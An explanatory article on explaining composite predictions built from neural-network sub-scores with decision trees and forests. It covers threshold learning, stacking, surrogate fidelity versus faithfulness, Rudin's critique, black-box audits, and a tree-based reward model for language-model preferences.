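# Explaining predictions built from neural-network sub-scores with a decision forest, and what the explanation loses

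## How a composite prediction is built

A computer system makes a composite prediction in two steps. First, one or more neural networks (models with many adjustable weights, which training tunes on past examples) turn the raw input into a few named numbers called sub-scores, such as "fraud risk" or "correctness". A second model, the top-level model, then uses the sub-scores to compute the final output, for instance whether to approve a loan. Builders often choose a decision tree or a decision forest for the top level because people can read a tree, whereas most people who act on a large network's output can make little sense of its weights. The value of the resulting explanation depends a good deal on how the builders trained the networks and the top-level model, and on which data.

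Write x for the raw input, say everything a lender holds on file about an applicant. Each network mᵢ maps x to one sub-score, so k networks give the list

s = (m₁(x), …, mₖ(x)),

and the top-level model T gives the output T(s). Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues (2021), in *SMACE*, use much the same notation for business systems that put decision rules on top of learned models, though their rules may also refer to raw inputs such as a customer's age. If T receives nothing but s, then whatever T uses about x has to pass through the sub-scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks of this stricter kind, which first predict concepts that people have named, such as a bone spur in a knee x-ray, and compute the final answer from those predictions alone.

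Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, point out that a bank's lending model may use a credit score from an outside firm, and that this score is often the output of another predictive model. A system that grades the answers of AI models can score each answer separately for correctness and clarity, then combine the two scores into one grade. Lopardo and colleagues give a product recommendation example in which a phone company offers a 10% discount to customers aged 45 or under whose churn risk, the predicted chance that they will leave, is at least 0.5. They add that explicit rules are practical because a company can change its policy by editing a rule, without retraining, and can enforce strict conditions, such as a minimum age, that a learned model handles badly.

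Chen and colleagues built a small version of the lending case from a data set on home-equity credit. They divided its 22 input features into three groups, trained a fraud model on one group and a neural credit model on another, then fed both models' scores and the remaining features into a tree-based bank model. The bank model separated good risks from bad with an area under the curve of 0.681, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

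A simpler, fictional lender is enough for most purposes. Its decision tree checks two scores and recommends approval when fraud risk is at most 0.30 and the repayment score is at least 0.60. Otherwise, it recommends declining the application.

| Applicant | Fraud risk | Repayment score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.58 | Decline |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | Approve |

A case's path is the list of questions and answers that leads to its result. For A, the answer to "Is fraud risk at most 0.30?" is yes, the answer to "Is the repayment score at least 0.60?" is no, and the result is "decline".

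### How a tree gets its thresholds

A person could write those two questions by hand, as a matter of policy, but more often a learning algorithm finds them in past cases with known outcomes. The usual method, described in *Decision Trees*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, starts with all the cases at one node. For every sub-score and every possible threshold, the algorithm divides the cases into those at or below the threshold and those above it, and measures how mixed the outcomes are on each side. It keeps the split that leaves the two sides least mixed, then repeats the process within each side until it reaches a depth limit or has too few cases left to split. Each end point, called a leaf, holds the answer for the cases that reach it.

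A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity,

H = Σ p_c (1 − p_c),

where p_c is the share of cases with outcome c. It is 0 when all outcomes agree and 0.5 when two outcomes are equally common. The algorithm looks for the split with the lowest weighted impurity,

G = (n_left / n) · H(left) + (n_right / n) · H(right),

where n counts the cases at the node. Suppose the lender has records of 100 past loans, and borrowers repaid 70 of them:

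| Fraud risk | Repayment score | Loans | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.30 | At least 0.60 | 60 | 57 |
| At most 0.30 | Below 0.60 | 20 | 9 |
| Above 0.30 | At least 0.60 | 12 | 3 |
| Above 0.30 | Below 0.60 | 8 | 1 |

Before any split, the impurity is 0.42. Splitting on fraud risk at 0.30 lowers it to 0.295, while splitting on the repayment score at 0.60 lowers it only to 0.329, so the tree splits on fraud risk first, provided no other threshold does better. Among the 80 low-fraud loans, the impurity is 0.289, and splitting on the repayment score lowers it to 0.195. Most high-fraud borrowers defaulted whatever their repayment score, so splitting that group again would change no decision. In applicant A's leaf, 9 of 20 past borrowers repaid, or 45%, so the tree declines A because most of them defaulted. In B's leaf, 57 of 60 repaid, or 95%. Everyone in a leaf gets the same estimate,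 so a low-fraud applicant with a repayment score of 0.15 would also get 45%.

The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each node and never revisits it. Practical algorithms work this way because finding the best overall tree is computationally intractable in general. Small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree, according to scikit-learn's documentation. In the lender's records, if three more of the twelve borrowers in the third row had repaid, the repayment score would have been chosen for the first split, by 0.286 to 0.322. A would still get a decline, but possibly on a path that doesn't test fraud risk.

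Trees can also overfit, growing too many branches and fitting chance patterns in the training data. Builders limit the depth, require a minimum number of cases in each leaf, or prune the tree afterwards. One pruning method minimizes R(T) + α|T|, where R(T) is the tree's error on the training data, |T| is its number of leaves and α is the penalty the builder sets for each leaf.

### From one tree to a forest

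A decision forest combines many trees, mainly to reduce that instability. In a random forest, each tree trains on its own random draw of the cases, and at each split the algorithm considers only a random selection of the inputs. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel. The number of inputs considered is commonly the square root of the total, rounded down. For the lender's two sub-scores that is one, so the algorithm picks a sub-score at random at each split and searches only for the threshold.

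A forest can combine its trees in more than one way, and the choice can change the result. According to scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods*, the original random forest counts the trees' votes, while scikit-learn's version averages their probabilities. Suppose three trees put an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.45, 0.48 and 0.75. Two of the three trees vote for default, but the average is 0.56, which favours approval.

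Gradient boosting, the other main type of forest, adds trees up one after another:

F(s) = h₁(s) + h₂(s) + … + h_M(s).

In a boosted forest, each new tree fits, roughly speaking, the errors that the sum of the earlier trees still makes, so each leaf holds a correction to that sum rather than a decision. For a yes-or-no outcome, a final function turns the total into a probability. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* states that a tree of depth h can capture interactions among up to h inputs, so trees of depth two are enough for any joint effect of fraud risk and repayment.

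### Why the top level needs held-out cases

Training one model on the outputs of others goes back at least to *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992), which proposed combining several learning methods instead of following the usual practice of picking the best one. In the basic procedure, the builder sets one case aside, trains every lower-level model on the rest, and has each of them predict the missing case. Those predictions, together with the correct answer, make one training example for the top-level model. The builder repeats this for every case, fits the top-level model to the resulting examples, and then retrains the lower-level models on all the data for use on new cases. Current software saves time by holding out larger blocks of cases, and scikit-learn's *StackingClassifier* uses five blocks by default.

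A model's outputs are better on its own training cases than on new ones. If the repayment network has memorised its training loans, it might give 0.97 to every loan that borrowers repaid and 0.04 to every loan they did not. A tree trained on the same loans then needs only one split on the repayment score, at any threshold between those two values, and ignores fraud risk. But new applicants get scores like 0.58, and no training loans scored in that range to show where the threshold should be. Scikit-learn's documentation warns of a "very high risk of overfitting" when the lower-level models have trained on the same data as the top level.

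In Wolpert's main example, all the lower-level models predict the final answer. The lender's fraud network predicts something else, but the same argument applies because T still needs sub-scores whose errors in training resemble their errors in use. If the lender buys a score from another firm, it cannot retrain that firm's network block by block. It can fit T only on loans that the firm did not use, and it may have to rely on the firm to identify them.

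Early evidence on whether a tree works well at the top level was mixed. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, stacked three kinds of lower-level model on ten data sets and compared each combination with the lower-level model that had done best in cross-validation. When the top level received soft scores (probabilities), a linear model beat that benchmark on nine data sets and tied on the tenth, but a decision tree lost to the benchmark on seven. With hard scores (only the predicted class), the tree won on five and lost on three. These results are a reason for caution, but they don't settle whether a forest would work well on neural-network scores, because none of the lower-level models was a neural network and the top level used a single tree.

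### Independent, sequential and joint training

Holding out cases determines which data T trains on, but the designer must also choose whether T's training inputs are the networks' sub-scores or the true values that the sub-scores estimate. Let c be those true values (whether there was fraud, whether the borrower kept up the payments) and y the correct final output. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training.

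In independent training, the networks learn to predict c from x, and T separately learns to predict y from the true c. The two layers meet only in use, when T receives m(x) in place of c. In sequential training the networks learn first, the builder freezes them, and T learns to predict y from m(x). In joint training both layers learn at once, by minimising

Σ [ L_Y(T(m(x)), y) + λ · L_C(m(x), c) ],

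where L_Y measures the error in the final output, L_C measures the error in the sub-scores, and λ sets how much the second counts. As λ goes to zero this becomes an ordinary network with no commitment to the names of its sub-scores. A very large λ brings it close to sequential training.

On bird photographs, with 200 species and 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts, Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model got 19.9% of test cases wrong. The independent and sequential models got 24.0% and 24.3% wrong, and an ordinary network 17.5%. On knee x-rays the regimes hardly differed, and the typical error on the severity grade was 0.418 for both sequential and joint training and 0.435 for independent. So the gain from joint training seems to depend heavily on the task. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, write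 that joint training can also let sub-scores drift from their intended meanings. They say that independent training keeps the meanings best, but T then has to work in use with noisy predictions that it was not trained on, and that sequential training is the compromise. Drift makes leakage possible, which is when a sub-score contains information that helps the final prediction but is not part of what its name describes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports signs of leakage in jointly trained models.

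The top-level models in Koh and colleagues' experiments were a linear layer and a small neural network. Using a tree or forest instead leaves fewer ways to train the system. Networks learn from a gradient, a signal passed back from the final error that shows how each weight should change. The standard random-forest algorithm passes no gradient down to its inputs, so it cannot train a network beneath it, as a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, explains. The tutorial's workaround is to train a shared neural layer underneath two neural models first, then fit two forests of 1,000 trees each on that layer's outputs. On synthetic data, each forest got about 79.9% of cases right, against 78.4% for the neural models. The layer's ten outputs have no names in the tutorial, but a builder could use the same method with named sub-scores and get something close to joint training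 under a forest.

Independent training suits the lender poorly for a different reason. The true values in past records are 1 for yes or 0 for no, so every threshold between 0 and 1 divides them in the same way, and the data give no reason to choose 0.60 over 0.40. A threshold of 0.60 can only be learned from sub-scores between 0 and 1, which requires sequential training. Wolpert's precaution is preferable here because Koh and colleagues' formula for sequential training uses the same cases to train both layers.

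Suppose the lender has done all this properly. A's path then gives a true reason for the decline: the repayment score was 0.58, and approval required 0.60. Because the tree itself makes the decision, fidelity, the share of cases in which an explanation and the system give the same output, is 100%. The path is also faithful at the level of the sub-scores, because it describes what the system computed. But it doesn't explain why the network produced 0.58 from x and not 0.61. That would require something like an attribution, a number for how much each raw input contributed. A also can't tell from the path whether the score measures repayment or something that was merely associated with repayment in the lender's records. And a less readable system might have correctly approved the loan from the same file.

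## The forest as decision-maker and the forest as imitation

Applicant A's path was exact because the lender's tree made the decision. The lender could instead let one large neural network decide straight from the application file, then train a tree to imitate the network's decisions so that staff have something to show applicants. A would still get a decline and a short list of threshold questions, perhaps in the same words, but the path would only be an estimate of why the network declined A, because the tree would have had no part in the decision. Such a tree is called a surrogate, a readable model fitted to another model's outputs. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because people describe both as explaining a decision with a tree or a forest.

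Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, give a real example of a tree that makes the decisions, for short-term loans in the UK. They start from a small tree that can reach a decision at every question. One with two questions declines anyone who has held their job for five years or less, then anyone who has ever defaulted, and approves the rest. They also train a group of neural networks on the tree's variables and plot how the networks' predictions change with each variable and each pair of variables. People then use the plots to reorder the tree's questions or add branches. Because the tree still makes the decisions, there is no need to measure how well it imitates the networks.

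### Fidelity and faithfulness

For a surrogate, that question matters a great deal. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define fidelity as how accurately a readable model imitates a black box. The calculation is the same as for accuracy, except that the black box's outputs replace the correct answers. For a system f, a surrogate g and n cases,

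fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

accuracy of g = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. When the output is a continuous number, researchers often report R² instead, the share of the variation in f's outputs that g reproduces.

A surrogate can closely match a network's predictions and still be inaccurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear model to its predictions. The linear model had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, and the network 0.87. So a lender that replaced its network with a surrogate could get less accurate predictions than if it had trained a simple model directly on real outcomes.

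Fidelity also depends on the cases in the sample. If the network approves 90% of applicants, a tree with no questions, which approves everyone, has a fidelity of 90%. Agreement on a sample also doesn't prove agreement on every possible input, and proving that can be very hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that even deciding whether one tree matches a given forest everywhere is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

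Faithfulness concerns how the system reaches its output. In *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, Stevens and De Smedt (2022) define it as how accurately an explanation mimics a model's behaviour, rather than its predictions. They warn that similar predictions do not guarantee similar behaviour.

An imitation can match every decision the lender's tree makes and still give different reasons. The lender's tree tests fraud risk first, and tests the repayment score only if fraud risk is at most 0.30. Suppose an imitation tests the repayment score first. Both trees approve only people with fraud risk of at most 0.30 and a repayment score of at least 0.60, so the imitation's fidelity is 100% across all possible applicants. But if applicant C has a fraud risk of 0.40 and a repayment score of 0.50, the lender's tree declines C for fraud risk without testing the repayment score, while the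 imitation declines C for the repayment score without testing fraud risk. Either score alone is enough to decline C, but only the first tree's path describes what the lender's system did.

Comparing outputs can't reveal this difference, so a test of faithfulness has to change something inside the system. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that describe large networks trained to make predictions from tables. It sets four criteria for counting a rule as a faithful surrogate. The rule's probabilities must correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the network's, and it must agree with the network on individual cases more often than chance. It must also pass an intervention test, which excludes rules that match the undisturbed network but depend on mechanisms they don't specify.

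A deciding tree passes that kind of test for the last step. If A's repayment score rises from 0.58 to 0.61 and fraud risk stays at 0.10, the output changes to approve, as the path implies. But two lenders could run the same tree on different repayment networks, one that relies on salary and one that relies on postcode. If both networks produced 0.58, A would get the same explanation from both lenders.

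### Where the disagreements fall

A single fidelity figure can hide a lot. Suppose the lender's surrogate tree imitates its network for 10,000 applicants, most of them easy to decide:

| Applicants | Number | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 8,000 | 99% | 80 |
| Borderline cases | 2,000 | 79% | 420 |
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |

The lender could truthfully advertise 95% fidelity, but 500 people would get a reason for a decision the system did not make, such as a path ending in "approve" for someone the network declined. Of those 500, 420 are borderline, which is more than one in five of all borderline applicants. Borderline applicants probably have the most use for an explanation, because a small change in their file could alter the result.

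The lender can catch these cases by running both models and withholding the path whenever they disagree. That leaves 500 people with no explanation. For the other 9,500, the check confirms only that the outputs match, and C's case shows that the models can produce the same output for different reasons.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in real data. Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in that middle range but fell to 0.29 in the lowest tenth of incomes. In the highest tenth it stayed near 0.65, but the surrogate predicted the actual prices better than the network did, so the steady R² did not show that the network had become less reliable.

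### Forests and trees fitted to opaque models

Palczewska, Markowska-Kaczmar and Neagu (2021), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Prediction for a Single Instance*, tested how well a random forest can explain a neural network's individual predictions. They split each of eight data sets into parts of roughly 60%, 20% and 20%, and trained a network with one hidden layer on the first part. They then replaced the correct answers in the first two parts with the network's outputs, trained a random forest on those two parts, and kept the third as new cases. They repeated this 50 times for each data set.

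The explanation was a list of contributions, one for each input. Whenever a split sends a case to a new node, the share of training cases in a given class changes, and the method credits that change to the input used in the split. It adds up each input's changes along the case's path through each tree, then averages the totals over the trees. In the lender's records, borrowers repaid 70% of all loans, 82.5% of the low-fraud loans and 45% of the loans in A's leaf. Fraud risk therefore contributes +12.5 percentage points to A's estimate, and the repayment score contributes −37.5.

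To decide which explanations to trust, Palczewska and colleagues found typical patterns of contributions for each class and assigned each new case to the class with the nearest pattern. If that class matched the network's output, they marked the explanation "certain". The table gives average results on new cases, using the better of their two methods for finding these patterns.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | Forest's fidelity | Marked certain |
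|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.0% | 97.6% | 97% |
| Iris flowers | 94.6% | 96.7% | 93% |
| Wine | 98.2% | 94.1% | 92% |
| Teaching evaluations | 53.3% | 93.4% | 87% |
| Wheat seeds | 93.2% | 92.2% | 93% |
| Waveforms | 85.9% | 84.1% | 74% |
| German credit | 73.6% | 81.4% | 90% |
| COX-2 inhibitors | 67.6% | 76.6% | 76% |

Average fidelity was about 90%, but it was never below 94.7% on the cases the forests had trained on, so fidelity measured on training data can be much too high. The teaching evaluations again show that a forest can have high fidelity and still often be wrong. The network got barely half the cases right, and the forest copied 93% of its answers, including mistakes.

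The "certain" label is useful as a filter. In one example, the network misclassified a virginica iris as versicolor, while the contributions pointed to setosa, and the method rejected the explanation. But the label compares one predicted class with another, so it is a second measure of fidelity. The design does not test whether the network relied on the inputs that the forest credits. The label also does not mean that the prediction was correct. On the German credit data, the method marked 180 of 200 explanations certain, and 35 of those 180 predictions were wrong. However, the forests were very small, with only as many trees as the data set had inputs (four for the irises), and larger ones might have imitated the networks better.

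A single small tree can do about as well on some data. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool for querying decision trees. The tool sets fidelity to 1 when the tree is the model itself and estimates it when the tree is a surrogate. In tests on one income data set and four credit data sets, surrogate trees at most three questions deep had fidelities from 76.7% (South German Credit) to 98.3% (Give Me Some Credit). Fitting a separate tree to the neighbourhood of each case raised fidelity on four of the five data sets, reaching 95.2% on South German Credit, but lowered it to 87.4% on Give Me Some Credit.

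High local fidelity can also be too easy to achieve. If every neighbour gets the same decision, a tree can match them all without finding where the decision would change. On South German Credit, only 65% of cases had a local tree that could provide a rule for what would have changed the outcome.

The *ReasonX* tests also include a person whom two models put in the higher income class. One model was a decision tree, which used capital gains and age. The other was XGBoost, a boosted forest, and the surrogate tree that imitated it used capital gains and education. Each explanation is correct for its own tree, but the models' agreement alone would not show which features each tree used.

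Larger networks are harder to imitate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) examines local surrogates of the kind popularized by LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's outputs around one case. As the networks grew more complex, linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest. Ordinary trees also lost fidelity, because each of their splits cuts straight across one input while a deep network's boundaries can curve. Trees with soft splits, which send a case down both branches with different weights, kept a high R². But a case in such a tree no longer follows a single path, and that path is most of what makes a tree easy to read.

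### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks surrogates are the wrong tool for serious decisions, however good they get. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

1. An explanation of a black box, as researchers commonly use the term, is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour.
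2. If the second model were completely faithful to what the first computes, it would equal the first.
3. Nobody would then need the first model, because the explanation could do its job.
4. So if people still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong about it for some inputs.
5. People can't know which explanations are wrong. If one in ten is, they can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the black box either.

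Rudin concludes that builders should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. That advice also depends on the separate, disputed claim that readable models are often just as accurate.

Rudin adds that high agreement doesn't make a surrogate faithful if it uses different inputs from the original model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a surrogate could predict the scores well from race and still be wrong about how COMPAS computes them.

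The third step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because an explanation can be exact and still unreadable. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) convert networks into trees that give the same outputs up to rounding error. Their method works most directly for networks built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Each node in the tree checks whether one of these units is on by comparing a weighted sum of the network's inputs with a threshold. Once a path has checked every unit, the rest of the network reduces to a linear formula at the leaf. A complete tree would have far too many nodes to be practical, so the method builds only the paths that training cases follow. Even then, extrapolation from smaller networks suggests that converting one with 10,000 hidden units would take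 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and each node can combine many inputs. Monke and colleagues call such trees "possibly too complex to understand" and summarise them as importance scores.

So a perfect copy can exist without making the network understandable. Rudin's conclusion holds if "explanation" means a readable model of the whole system, because when no readable model matches the network exactly, every readable model is wrong somewhere. But a statement about a single decision can still be true, even though it can't replace the network. For example, anyone with access to the network can check the statement "The network would have approved this application if the debt had been $1,000 lower" by changing the debt and running the network again.

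The last step is also too strong. Users can run both the surrogate and the system to see when their outputs differ. But when the outputs agree, users can't easily tell whether the reasons behind them differ, which is the more serious problem for someone who wants a reason.

Rudin's argument doesn't apply to the lender's deciding tree, because that tree makes the decision itself and doesn't imitate another model. The argument does apply if staff fit a small tree to the repayment network to explain why A received a sub-score of 0.58, because that tree would be a second model imitating the network.

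Rudin's examples suggest some tolerance for systems whose final step is readable but whose earlier steps are opaque. In one, a bird classifier, deep network layers feed a layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. A weighted sum of the similarities determines the species. Rudin counts this as interpretable because the comparisons are the model's actual computations. The lender's system has a similar structure, but a person can look at two pictures of a sparrow's head and judge whether they are alike, whereas A has only the number 0.58 and the name of the score.

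Rudin also complains that a correct explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense, and this complaint does apply to the lender's tree. In Rudin's example, two heat maps show which parts of a dog photograph an image classifier used as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly identical, so knowing which parts the network used doesn't explain the label. "Your repayment score was too low" is more informative, but it too identifies what mattered without explaining how the network produced the score.

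### Surrogates as tools for audit

Defenders of surrogates can answer that an auditor needs only leads worth checking, not a replacement for the system. Outside auditors often have no say in which model a company uses, and may only be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Rudin concedes part of this. In one case, a network that read chest x-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin writes that even an "explainable model", the kind she argues against, would have exposed the problem.

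An auditor can compare error rates across groups without a surrogate. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk about twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. This finding compares outputs with outcomes, so it holds whether or not race is an input. The claim that COMPAS *uses* race is about how it computes its scores, and a surrogate's fidelity to those scores is not enough to establish it.

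In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested an audit against known answers. They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 three times, using only their predictions for inputs it chose. The surrogates it built to imitate the models reached an average R² of 0.976, and 0.941 for the neural networks, which were the hardest to imitate. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

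This is good evidence that auditors can find large flaws without reading a model's weights. It is weaker evidence that surrogates help, because GPT-6 Astra could also probe the models directly, and the test doesn't separate what it learned by probing from what it learned from its surrogates. The surrogates were also barely readable, with a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang's custom script found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing which kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra's prompt listed the same three kinds, so the test doesn't show how well it would find a kind it hadn't been told about.

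The audits also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those were real effects too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. They recommend having a program test every report against the model before a person reads it. An auditor with query access can do this, because ruling out a wrong lead takes only a few more queries. Applicant A has one letter and no access to the network, so they cannot tell whether a reason they are given is real.

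## What a single tree says about one recommendation

Suppose the lender writes to applicant A and gives the full path: A's fraud risk was at most 0.30, A's repayment score was below 0.60, and so the lender declined the application. All of this is true, but the letter leaves out that A missed the repayment threshold by only 0.02 and that A's fraud risk had no effect on the decision.

### How close the case came

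A path shows which side of each threshold a case fell on, but not how far from it. An applicant with a fraud risk of 0.29 and a repayment score of 0.15 would get the same letter as applicant A. The lender can fix this by printing each score beside its threshold. Applicant A could then see that they passed the fraud test by 0.20 and missed the repayment test by 0.02.

Distances along the path can still mislead. Applicant C, with a fraud risk of 0.40 and a repayment score of 0.50, faced only one test and missed its threshold by 0.10. But if C's fraud risk fell to 0.30, the tree would then test the repayment score, and the lender would decline C again. The distance to the nearest leaf with a different answer is more useful. To reach that leaf, A needs 0.02 more on the repayment score, while C needs 0.10 less fraud risk and 0.10 more on the repayment score, which C's path doesn't test.

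Whether A's 0.02 shortfall is small depends on how much retraining the repayment network on slightly different records would change its scores. If scores typically moved by 0.05, A would be practically tied with someone who scored 0.61 and got the loan. If they moved by only 0.001, the shortfall would mean more. The tree doesn't show how much the scores would vary, because it treats 0.58 as an exact number.

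### Conditions that made no difference

The decision on A would have been the same with a fraud risk of 0.90, so "fraud risk at most 0.30" is on the path but isn't a reason for the decline. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call such a condition redundant. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a simple test, which is to remove the condition and check whether the remaining ones still rule out every path in the tree that ends in a different answer. If they do, the condition is redundant.

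Only one path in the lender's tree ends in approval, and it requires a repayment score of at least 0.60. Applicant A's score is below that, so A would be declined whatever the fraud risk. Applicant B, whom the lender approved, had to meet both the repayment and fraud-risk conditions, because failing either one leads to a decline.

The fraud condition is redundant for the decision, but A's low fraud risk would matter if the lender used repayment rates to set an interest rate. In the lender's records, 45% of the borrowers in A's leaf repaid, compared with 20% of those with a fraud risk above 0.30.

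Redundant conditions are common even in trees that researchers designed to be easy to read. Izza and colleagues examined published examples from algorithms that search for the best small tree and found redundant conditions in 55% to 75% of the paths. One path tested five features when two were enough to determine the answer.

Sometimes no tree can avoid unnecessary conditions. Suppose a lender declines anyone who has at least one of m warning flags. A tree has to check the flags one at a time, so an applicant whose only flag is checked last follows a path with m conditions, m − 1 of which make no difference to the decision. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that gets all the cases right has such a path.

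They conclude that people should not call decision trees interpretable if "interpretable" means having short explanations. This is a better argument against printing raw paths than against using trees, because the paper's algorithms remove redundant conditions in negligible time. But removing conditions can't add a reason based on a score that the path never tested, such as C's low repayment score.

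### A tree that chooses between two AI answers

The lender's tree is invented and has only two sub-scores. *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees* (Min Li, January 2025) describes a real system with the same design. RLHFlow, a project that shares code for training language models on human feedback, published the work. The system is a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer so that developers can train language models to give better ones. Reward models are usually large networks that give each answer a single score without explaining it.

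Li's main version uses a network with 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The network rates each of two answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The system subtracts one answer's ratings from the other's, and a decision tree at most three questions deep uses the five differences to predict which answer people prefer. If r¹ and r² are the two lists of ratings, the output is

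f(r¹ − r²),

the estimated chance that people prefer answer 1.

The ratings come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 people in the United States rated pairs of answers to 10,681 prompts, scoring each answer in whole points from 0 to 4 on each of the five qualities. At least three people rated each answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added the raters' judgments of which answer in a pair was better and by how much. Raters could not call a valid pair equal. After pairs with too much disagreement or no clear overall preference were dropped, 7,118 pairs remained.

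To choose each question, Li's tree uses log-loss instead of the Gini impurity. Let y be 1 if people preferred answer 1 and 0 if they preferred answer 2, and let p be the share of pairs on one side of a split for which y is 1. The loss for that side is

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

and the algorithm picks the question with the lowest total over both sides. A side where everyone made the same choice adds nothing to the loss, and an evenly divided side adds the most per pair. The rule works for loans too. In the lender's records of 100 loans, the loss before any split is 61.1 (using natural logarithms). Splitting on fraud risk lowers it to 47.1 and splitting on the repayment score lowers it to 50.7, so the tree would start with fraud risk under either rule.

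### Trees for human and machine judges

Before building the reward model, Li used the same kind of tree to compare human judges with language models. Li showed 34 models up to 2,448 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, and Li kept only the choices that stayed the same. Thirteen models were consistent on less than half of the pairs, and Li dropped any model below 20% consistency.

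Li then fitted a separate tree to each judge's choices, using the differences between the human ratings as inputs. The trees for people and for OpenAI's GPT-4o were very similar, with helpfulness at the root (the first question), correctness in the second layer and coherence in the third. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, had verbosity at the root. Li concludes that Llama-3.1-8B overvalues long or detailed answers compared with people.

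These trees are surrogates, and GPT-4o never saw the human ratings, so the match between its tree and the human one doesn't show that GPT-4o and the raters reached their choices in the same way. The Llama tree is best treated as a lead for an audit, which could test it directly by changing an answer's length and checking whether Llama's choice changes.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, developed a test of this kind for reward models. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make it better or worse on one quality, then checked whether the reward model's preference flipped. In one example, about school exams, making the preferred answer vaguer lowered its score but did not flip the preference, while making it encourage cheating did.

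### What the benchmark scores show

Li built the reward model from an existing 27-billion-parameter one developed by Skywork. Skywork says it trained the series on only 80,000 preference pairs from public sources. Li retrained just the last layer so that the network gave five ratings instead of one score, then fitted the tree to those ratings and the human choices. The tree makes the decision itself, so it is not a surrogate.

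This is sequential training, but Li fitted the rating layer and the tree on overlapping data. Wolpert's warning about held-out cases therefore applies, though it probably matters less than usual because a single linear layer can't memorise examples as easily as a whole network.

Li tested the system on *RewardBench* (2024), a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A model's score is the percentage of prompts for which it prefers the better answer, averaged over four categories. Li repeated the whole procedure with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

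| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B base model | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| 27B with tree | 95.4 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 93.9 | 99.2 |
| 8B base model | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 8B with tree | 94.5 | 96.6 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 98.6 |

The larger tree model was at the top of the leaderboard in January 2025, so a readable last step did not prevent a top ranking. But the table doesn't show that the tree caused the improvement, because the tree models also learned from new human ratings and choices that Li did not give to the base models. This extra data might have raised the scores with any top-level model.

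Dorka's system in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* is a rough control. It started from the same 27B base model and also predicted the five HelpSteer2 ratings, but combined them with a small neural network. It scored 94.4, barely above the base model, which suggests that the ratings alone don't explain Li's gain. However, Dorka trained the combining network on Skywork's preference pairs, while Li trained the tree on the HelpSteer2 choices, so the difference could come from the data. A cleaner test would drop the tree and pick the answer that Li's network rates as more helpful.

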